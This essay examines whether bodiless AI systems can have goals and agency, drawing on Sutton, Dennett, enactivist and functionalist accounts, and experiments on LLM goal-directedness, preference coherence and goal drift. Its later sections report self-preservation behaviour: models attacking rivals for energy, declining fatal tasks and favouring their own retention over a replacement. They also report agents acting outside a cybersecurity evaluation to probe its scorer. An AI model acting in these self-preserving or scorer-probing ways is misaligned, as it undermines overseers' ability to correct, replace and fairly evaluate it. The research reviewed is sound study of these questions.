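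The zebra example is a good reply to the claim that a mind can learn everything from its own experience, but a weaker reply to the claim that goals come from reward. Evolution kept the zebra's inherited abilities for their effects on the world, since foals that couldn't keep up with their mothers tended to die. Training on text can also supply a starting structure, but it selects that structure for predicting the next token, not for its effects on the world.

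### Human ratings and checkable answers

Sutton's argument is about text prediction, but companies also train their models with reinforcement learning on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Both give the model a reward, which makes one answer better than another.

In preference training, raters usually compare answers without trying them out. A rater who approves of heating the bolt is prejudging the advice, as the expert did with the cake recipe. If the user rated the same advice after trying it, the reward would be grounded, because the user would be judging the result and not only the proposal. Silver and Sutton count people as part of an agent's environment, and compare this to a dog whose experience includes its owner.

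Checkable answers come closer to Silver and Sutton's demand. When a program runs a model's code on test cases, the score depends on what the code does, whereas checking a mathematical answer against a known one relies on what somebody has already worked out. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as an example of progress beyond human data, but they warn that training a model to match experts' answers can pass on the experts' mistakes. That risk is small in competition mathematics, because the known answers are almost certainly right, but it would be larger in medicine, where experts have often been wrong.

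Sutton conceded to Patel that a model trained to solve mathematical problems can have the goal of finding a proof. He considers mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world. Coding falls somewhere between the two, because a model can't deduce everything an unfamiliar program will do but can run it to find out.

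### When learning stops

Sutton also demands that a system keep learning for as long as it is in use. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, the company the two men founded, he complained that commercial models' "weights never change". Javed, his former student, did not mind any amount of training before release, but he objected to the learning stopping afterwards.

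Their reason, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, so no training can prepare a system for the particular part of the world it will encounter. An assistant may know what customers usually want and still have to learn what one customer wants. Patel (2025) came to a similar view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that companies were building practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, and argued that this whole approach is doomed if AI is really close to learning as people do.

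Defenders of language models reply that the models do learn in use, but from the text they read instead of by changing their weights. If the user reports that heating the bolt ruined the part, the model can suggest something else in the same conversation. Karpathy counts this as adaptation, and points to memory files that carry notes from one session to the next. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's own paper supports the defenders. It defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and allows the adaptation to happen in the model's context as well as in its weights.

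Javed answers that new text only changes the situation the model is responding to. Training has already fixed how it will respond to each kind of text. He contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A model with notes can record that a method failed and avoid it, which is a modest form of learning from experience. But the notes can't change the abilities the model uses to read and apply them.

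Some products do change their weights. Javed gives the example of Cursor's Tab, a model that completes programmers' code. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and then updates the model for all of them. This may improve the product, but one user can't teach her own copy something that the others don't want.

Updating from a single user's experience is difficult because a network that learns from one new example can lose much of what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this problem can be solved. He would give every weight its own learning rate and let the system learn those rates, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network trained for a long time loses the variety it started with. Javed doesn't expect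 these methods to work on existing language models, which would have to be retrained from scratch. Sutton hasn't yet combined the methods successfully, but hopes to in the next couple of years.

For tasks that a program can check, training on checkable answers therefore meets Sutton's requirement for a standard of right and wrong, but it doesn't meet his requirement for continued learning. The lack of continued learning doesn't show that a released model has no goals. A person who can no longer form new memories still wants to eat, and Butlin's game player is still trying to win after its weights are frozen. On Butlin's theory, a model that acquired a goal through reward keeps it after release, even though it can no longer get better at achieving it by changing its weights.

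## The view that agency needs neither a body nor bodily needs

Functionalists think a system is an agent if its behaviour is organised around outcomes in the right way, whatever it is made of. A language agent could therefore qualify without a body or any needs. On this view, neither what keeps a system going (the enactivists' question) nor how it learned (Butlin's) settles whether it is an agent. It is hard, though, to define "the right way" so that rocks and earthquakes don't count as agents.

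### Predicting a chess computer

Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from detailed knowledge of its program. Neither is practical during a game. A much easier method is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then ask what a sensible player would do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls these three methods the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. The intentional stance rarely picks out a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

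Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great variety has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further question about whether it really has them. He excludes a lectern because everybody already knows it will stay where it is, so attributing to it a desire to stay adds nothing to the prediction. For the chess computer, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict its moves.

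A harder objection, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body could predict what people do without attributing beliefs and desires to them. This seems to imply that people have beliefs only from the viewpoint of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Dennett holds that people can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective fact.

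Dennett grants a thermostat a handful of beliefs, but hardly beliefs about heat, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines adding a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and gives more reason to say that its internal states are about the warmth of a particular room. Dennett therefore agrees with defenders of grounding that rich connections to the world matter, but he thinks additions such as a camera and the ability to buy fuel can supply them.

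### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper distinguishes behaviour that occurs because it produces an outcome from behaviour that just happens to produce it. Its example of the second kind is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

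Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in one of the outer two. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse sometimes slips the other way. If it slips a quarter of the time and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| How the world works | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance after choosing left |
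|---|---|---|
| Slips 25% of the time, cheese usually on the right | 70% | 30% |
| Slips 25% of the time, cheese usually on the left | 30% | 70% |
| Slips 75% of the time, cheese usually on the right | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that learns about these changes over repeated trials and switches to the left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do just as well in the first situation but fail the test.

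The same kind of experiment can identify the goal. If the experimenters give out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions, but it can fail when those assumptions don't hold. For example, if a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats all their decisions as those of one agent.

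Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If its heater were replaced with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would keep switching the device on in the cold and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They think simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

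Suppose a new chess rule makes captured pieces change sides. A network with frozen weights that chooses a move directly from the position would play as before and fail the test. Kenton and colleagues say that trained policies in general fail, though the training process passes because it would produce a different policy under the new rule. A program that searches through future moves would change its play if someone changed its stored rules. Whether it passes depends on whether changing those rules counts as informing the program or rebuilding it. Butlin, who judges agency by how a system learned, reaches nearly the opposite verdicts on both programs.

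Suppose a language agent is repairing a website, and someone has changed the server's restart command so that it only pauses the server. If the agent sees that the site is still down, reads the manual and finds another command rather than repeating the old one, it has adapted to the change, even though its weights are the same. An experimenter also has to check what the agent is responding to, because, as Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, language models may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt.

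Sutton's colleague Javed could object that the agent hasn't adapted its policy, because it applies the same fixed network to new text. He would be right if "policy" means the rule for choosing the next token given the text, but the rule for choosing a command when a server is broken has changed. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues for this kind of dependence in general, using a definition of agency based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues'.

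Enactivists have a principled way to draw a system's boundary, since a bacterium makes its own membrane, but functionalists have to choose one, and their choice can change whether the system counts as an agent. The functionalist test may also exclude the bacterium, putting it in the same position as the thermostat. If the sugar it swims towards became harmful, the bacterium might well keep swimming towards it, while natural selection would gradually change the species.

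### Four abilities without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defends a related claim about intelligence, defining embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Computers take up space, but Ma and Narayanan discount this because the same program would give the same results on other hardware. They define an agent as something that perceives and acts in a continuous loop, which it can do entirely in a digital environment.

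Ma and Narayanan take five published definitions of intelligence and argue that any agent with four abilities would satisfy all of them. The abilities are motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They then argue that an agent can have each of these without a body.

Motivation requires ranking some states above others. Ma and Narayanan say that symbols alone provide no such ranking, so it has to come from a connection to the agent's environment. They say the fact that every intelligent agent so far has had a living body doesn't show that intelligence needs one. For them, survival is a hard, long-lasting goal, and a demanding enough digital goal could replace it. But enactivists see survival as the source of an organism's goals. Ma and Narayanan also allow that a program could be intelligent even if it only follows instructions. So even if they are right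 about intelligence, a system could meet their standard without having goals of its own.

The argument about prediction relies on language models, which predict text extremely well and, in Ma and Narayanan's view, need no grounding to do so. But when they match the four abilities to the published definitions, they list the ability to predict what will happen after an action. As Sutton complained, that is different from predicting text.

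Ma and Narayanan argue that an understanding of causes comes from interaction. An agent that can act and see what changes can learn which changes it caused, provided the environment follows consistent rules. Their evidence is that language models perform better when they can use tools. This shows that feedback is useful, but a model could use it without understanding causes. Ma and Narayanan also think interaction solves Searle's problem of the man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding them. Searle had already considered putting the man's room inside a robot, and replied that the robot's camera would only bring the man more symbols he didn't understand.

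To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to value states and a way to reach better ones. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that learned to play Go and chess better than people. This is the best-supported step in their argument, but board games have fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaFold, which they also cite, learned from known protein structures rather than by trial and error. They also count changes to something outside the agent as learning, so a language agent that keeps notes in a file would qualify, though Sutton and Javed would not accept that.

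Even if each ability is possible without a body, it doesn't follow that one system could have them all. Ma and Narayanan therefore imagine a language agent on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It writes and sells software, compares its sources of income and expands the best ones. A cooperative person transfers money, verifies identities and passes checks designed to stop bots, but does only what the agent directly instructs.

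Ma and Narayanan's example makes such an agent easy to imagine, but it leaves out much of what their opponents care about. Computing and energy cost the agent practically nothing, so it doesn't have to work to obtain them. When a task requires a body, the agent uses the helper's. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably come first from systems with bodies, and that learning how physical objects behave may be too inefficient to be practical without a body.

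### Individual histories and borrowed tools

Some philosophers require more than the right behaviour but less than a living body. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, start from people and higher animals and describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". Three factors always influence what an agent does:

- its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual
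- its *adaptive repertoire*, the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings
- its *external environment*.

The agent's actions also change these factors, and it can develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open other objects. Single-celled organisms don't qualify, because their reactions seem to depend on their kind and not on individual experience. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid the word "embodiment" because it might exclude most artificial systems without good reason.

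Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the model to two systems from 2023. In a simulated town called Smallville, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, ChatGPT controlled characters that recorded their experiences, drew conclusions from them and planned their days. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's party. She invited others, some of whom passed the invitation on, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters could count as genuine agents within the simulation. Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4, worked in a real chemistry laboratory, where it searched the web, ran code and operated equipment. But its tools were fixed, and its memory reset after each experiment.

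Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining the Smallville memory with tools like Coscientist's, and letting the agent learn to use new ones. Language agents that keep notes and write their own software now come close to this design. It is harder to tell whether such agents form new goals. A Smallville character who accepts an invitation has a new plan, but ChatGPT may just be writing what such a character would plausibly do. Park and colleagues compared the characters to Disney's animated ones and did not claim that they had genuine agency.

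### What counts as a body

Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, that an agent needs at least a sense of embodiment. She distinguishes being a body from having one. Any connected lump of matter is a body, but having a body also requires sensing the outside world. To be embodied, a thinker must also directly control the movement of some objects. These objects don't have to be attached to the thinker, so a device that sensed its surroundings and controlled lights and fans in other rooms could be embodied.

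Miller argues for the requirement from what it means to act intentionally. Someone who throws a basketball expects it to follow a certain path, and learns to throw better by comparing what she expected with what happened. Without feedback, she could never learn what each signal to her muscles does. Chalmers's imagined thinker without senses might do arithmetic, but on this account it couldn't be an agent.

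Miller then considers a brain that receives all its signals from a simulated world. It isn't embodied, because it controls no physical objects, but it can still act, because the simulation lies outside it and its expectations can turn out to be wrong. She says that the dreamer's own brain produces everything in a dream, so there is no difference between expecting a result and getting it. That seems doubtful, since dreams often surprise people. The argument also supports less than the phrase "sense of embodiment" suggests. It requires only feedback from something outside the agent, and a chess program gets that from its opponent's moves without representing itself as having a body.

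Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "body" means. The table applies the different accounts to a character that can see, move and remember in a simulated town.

| Account | Does the character have a body? | Can it be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Narayanan | No by their definition, though they also write of "virtual" embodiment | Yes |
| Miller | No, but it can have a sense of embodiment | Yes |
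| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | They leave bodies out of their definition | Yes, within the simulation |
| Chen and Chen | Yes, if its condition limits what it can do | Only if it also meets their other conditions |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | A body it doesn't maintain isn't enough | No |

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil compare Coscientist's modules to the tools, or the body, that people use to intervene in their surroundings. Miller would count laboratory equipment as part of an agent's body if the agent sensed and acted through it directly. An enactivist can accept this way of speaking and still deny that the laboratory gives Coscientist a reason to do anything. Agreeing to call the equipment a body would not settle whether an agent needs to have something at stake.

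### Beliefs, desires and degrees

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, according to several leading theories of belief and desire, some language agents already have both. A language agent can store its goals, plans and observations as sentences, which guide its actions much as beliefs and desires guide a person's. Unlike a novelist's notes on what a character wants, which do nothing unless the novelist acts on them, the stored sentences lead the agent to take one action instead of another.

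In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A chess program might score high on planning but have almost no effect outside the game, while a language agent with access to a company's servers could have large effects but plan badly. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also rejects a single scale, because a system can meet some conditions for agency without meeting others, especially if it is engineered. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) uses a simpler measure, ranking an agent's complexity by how complex its model of its environment is.

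Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep a threshold for agency because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. People rely on machines but trust other people, and they might remove safeguards from a system they took for an agent like themselves. But this is more a reason to use the word carefully than to think there is a single threshold. A system could be goal-directed enough to need close supervision long before anyone should trust it.

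Critics often object that broad definitions of agency count too many things as agents. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier makes this objection to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who count anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. They accept that by this definition a person does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause". Kenton and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by excluding earthquakes, which would shake the ground in the same way whatever the shaking led to.

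Their definition is still broad. A navigation app that changes its route when a road closes seems to meet it in much the same way as the language agent. One remedy is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about Dennett, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it is one. Ward ties the degree of agency to how robustly a system pursues coherent goals across a range of environments. The app would score low because it adapts in only one way, and so would a chess program because it can only play chess.

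Whether the criteria for agency are still too easy to meet depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to know whether a language agent will look for a way around a blocked command can block the command and see. Someone who wants to know whether switching the agent off would harm it needs different evidence, because the agent could find a way around every obstacle and still have nothing to lose by being switched off.

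## Do systems without bodies pursue goals?

Experimenters can't observe a goal directly, but they can look for four signs of one. An agent with a goal should carry on when something gets in its way and find another means when the usual one fails. Its preferences should stay much the same when the setting or the wording changes. If it has goals of its own, it should also pursue something that nobody assigned. The views about agency lead to different expectations for a language agent without a body.

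| View | What to expect from a language agent without a body |
|---|---|
| Enactive | It may pursue assigned tasks well, but no goal will come from its own condition |
| Homeostatic | The same, unless it regulates some internal variable, in which case its priorities should follow its needs |
| Reward | It will pursue what its training rewarded, while a model trained only to predict text will at most imitate someone with a goal |
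| Functionalist | It can show all four signs, to varying degrees |

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but not perfectly competent, can predict each move with a probability of 0.8 for the cheese's side and 0.2 for the other. An observer who guesses gives each side 0.5. The score is the difference between their average log probabilities:

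(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The general formula is

score = maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(action | situation) − log (1/n)],

where n is the number of possible actions and β stands for how competently the system pursues the goal. The term π_β is the behaviour one would expect at that level of competence if the system were otherwise as random as possible. Because the formula picks the β that predicts best, a clumsy system can still get a positive score. A system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect, so a weather forecaster can't be goal-directed towards sunshine. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its behaviour just as well.

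MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that had to reach a square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as the agents' moves became more random. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the target, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent aimed at it.

The measure is hard to apply to language models. If the outcome is the text a model writes, any model that writes consistently is trivially fully goal-directed towards its own words. Researchers also have to be able to run other behaviours in the same environment. The score mixes effort with ability, since a clumsy mouse scores lower than a deft one that tries no harder.

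### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, pulled the two apart. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has for the goal in its instructions:

GD = (actual result − result of random choices) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random choices).

In one of their tasks, a model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were typically off by 10 percent. To test how well a model could measure, the researchers had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres,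 the simulated agent's towers 17, and the model's towers 16.5. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway.

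Those two models also used nearly all of their ability when the software interfered with their work. In a task that required two towers of about equal height, the software replaced a model's move with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia, each with a probability of 20 percent. In a separate test of persistence, a tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that rebuilt more had mostly scored higher on the main tasks, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

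Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short of its full ability. Everitt and colleagues suggest this may be because companies also train models to keep their output short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking a tenth measurement, much as an animal's pursuit of food conflicts with saving energy. A low score on the assigned goal therefore doesn't show that a model has no other goals. The tests also date from early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

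Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, continued this work by looking inside a model. They cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) among the arguments that behaviour alone can't establish what a system is aiming at. Their agent, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, had to navigate walled grids to a goal square, one step at a time, using a text map. It did equally well when they rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal.

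When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The instructions explained what the key was for, so the agent did not have to work that out. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text that keys mean progress in a game. If so, the assigned goal explains most of what the agent did, and a habit learned from human writing explains some of the rest.

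Probes also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58 percent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct if that map had been accurate. This may mean that the agent pursues the goal with an inaccurate picture of where things are, but the evidence is suggestive at best. A random mistake will sometimes look correct on a wrong map too, and overall the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the recovered map did. Altering the model's activity at single layers where the probes read the map did not change the agent's moves, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the map.

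### Staying with a task for hours

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates from time to time, covers much longer tasks than stacking five blocks. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks and estimates an agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent fails half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works.

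In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR adds that its original tasks were all software engineering or research, and that the abilities of AI systems differ greatly between kinds of tasks.

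The horizons matter here because finishing a long task usually requires recovering from mistakes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake at each one. If one mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, of the time. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. The two main factors correspond to the first two signs of a goal, persistence and a change of means.

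An agent can also complete many steps competently but lose track of their goal. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of this "goal drift", in which agents had to pursue one goal over more than 100,000 tokens despite competing goals. All the agents drifted more when the task was long, required them to adapt and put them under pressure to change course. This seems to happen partly because agents become more likely to repeat patterns from the text as it grows.

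Newer agents are better at keeping to their goals, but they can still pick up a different goal from another agent's record. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares for a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise its profits, and recent models stuck to this under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could read what it had done, they often continued in the wrong direction.

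### Stable preferences

An agent with real preferences should choose consistently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. If a larger model preferred A to B and B to C, it was more likely than a smaller one to also prefer A to C, and a single ranking of outcomes by value predicted more of its choices.

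Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a ranking to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes, prepared seven versions of each, from worst to best, and had models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. The table gives the percentage of the 3,000 pairings in which the model chose the outcome at least as often each time it improved.

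| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, contrary to what *Utility Engineering* would suggest. Reasoning helped the smallest model more than extra size did. A model fails the test if it shows a single small dip among the seven versions, but passes if it rejects all seven every time. The scores therefore don't measure how strong the preferences are, but they show that even a good model's choices are often inconsistent.

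When a model chooses between descriptions, it also doesn't have to act on its choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, picking shorter tasks when the work was something like alphabetizing words than when it was creative. They also preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ajayi and colleagues, who compared three sizes of one model on a different measure.

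Nobody told the models to avoid tedium, so these preferences could be unassigned goals. But the models could also be imitating people, who dislike tedium and write about it. To count as the model's own, a preference should at least survive a change of role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested something close to this by asking Llama-3.3-70B to compare countries on matters such as beauty and culture. Rewording the question made a statistically significant difference in only 3 of 30 cases. Changing the setting, for example from a school to a news site or a video blog, made a significant difference in 31 of 60 cases, when chance alone would produce about 3. The choices were therefore fairly stable within a setting but much less so between settings.

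Context also affects people's choices, as the game with default baskets showed, so a model whose choices shift with context may still have preferences. But the shifts make it harder to tell whether a preference belongs to the model or to the role it is playing.

### Survival in simulated worlds

A system might try to stay alive even if no one gives it that goal. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control creatures on a grid. A creature uses energy at every step, gains energy from food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another creature and take its energy. The instructions described these rules without setting a goal.

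Creatures controlled by GPT-4o-mini reproduced to a large population where food was plentiful. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as an intrinsic drive, but reproducing was one of only a handful of actions available, and a model that tried them all would have reproduced too. The harder test put two creatures with little energy side by side in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of the trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of the trials.

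The researchers then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83 to 17 percent. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that its earlier aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the aggression seems more likely to have come from the story, since that was all that changed. The creature had the same energy and the same prospect of dying in both versions, so a need to survive should have had the same effect. All the percentages are also multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials for each. With so few trials, a difference as large as five attacks against one would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

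In another experiment, models were told to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of the trials when they had to cross poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the poison. An agent that cared only about the task might also hesitate, because it couldn't collect the treasure if it died, so the refusals may not show that the models put survival before the task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues more generally that such behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals competently, without any drive like an animal's.

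Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. In most stories about starvation, somebody fights for the food, so a model that continues the story plausibly will do the same, whether or not it has anything to lose. They saw similar behaviour when they replaced "kill" with "eliminate", but the story was still about survival. A better control would keep the rules and replace "energy", "die" and "attack" with invented words. If the creatures still protected their supplies, imitation of familiar stories would be a much less likely explanation.

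*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation without simulating death. A model sees performance figures for a working AI system and a possible replacement, and recommends whether to switch. It does this once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The figures are identical, so the recommendation should be too. If the model recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second, the benchmark counts this as a bias towards self-preservation. But the model may be arguing for whichever side its instructions put it on, as a lawyer does for a client.

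### Agents without an assignment

If models have goals of their own, these should show up when the models have nothing else to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had memory and ran in a continuous loop without a task. Their behavior depended on the model and wasn't random. No agent asked for greater capabilities or expressed displeasure at the limits of its tools. Training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the patterns, according to the paper.

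*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks, keeps notes and carries on after finishing each task. The agent could sustain projects of several steps. It chose each project itself, but people had given it the task of choosing.

Agents can also develop aims during an assignment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that acted outside a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR interprets their behavior as mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

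### What each view can accept

| View | Results it can accept unchanged | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enactive | Success at long tasks and recovery from mistakes | A system that does nothing to maintain itself but forms a goal and keeps it across roles, without having copied it from people |
| Homeostatic | The same, and survival behaviour that depends on the story | Lasting priorities of the system's own without any internal variable to regulate |
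| Reward | Goal-directedness in models trained with reward | Equal goal-directedness in a model trained only to predict text |
| Functionalist | Goal-directedness that is partial and varies between models | Goals so dependent on wording and role that assuming them doesn't help anyone predict behaviour |

Barandiaran and Almendros never denied that language models can perform tasks, so success at long tasks doesn't count against their view. METR's results are some evidence against Jaeger's prediction that programs would fail at ambiguous problems, but software tasks with a definite test of success are not the messy situations he had in mind. There may also be no result that could count against the enactive view. If an agent kept a goal of its own through every change of role, an enactivist could still say that the goal wasn't really the agent's, because the agent doesn't maintain itself. The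 claim would then follow from a definition of "own", and experiments could neither support nor refute it.

On the homeostatic view, calling the situation on the grid a game shouldn't change what energy is worth to a creature, but it changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal. A defender can answer that these creatures had no needs in the relevant sense, because their energy was only a number in the text that the model read. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a closer approximation, in which departures from a safe range of energy or temperature reduce the reward an agent learns from:

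reward = success at the task − λ × departure from the safe range.

The weight λ sets how much the agent's condition counts relative to its task. Chen and Chen mention a simulated robot of roughly this kind, which has variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity and learns made-up words through a caregiver's responses to them. In *Artificial Id* (2026), the language model does the reasoning and has a separate drive added to it. The experimenters shape this drive by varying it and seeing which versions persist, which removes some of the designer's choice over what the system needs. The homeostatic view would gain real support if such an agent put its needs before its assignment whatever story surrounded them, while the same language model without those needs did not.

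Sutton's view is the hardest to judge from these experiments. Most of the models had some training with reward, so the results can't show whether reward was necessary. R1-Zero and its base model would make a good comparison. A base model is worse at following instructions, but Everitt and colleagues designed their formula to allow for differences in ability. If the base model used its abilities as fully as R1-Zero did, reward would look less important than Sutton thinks. The useless key already suggests that training on text leaves habits that compete with an assigned goal.

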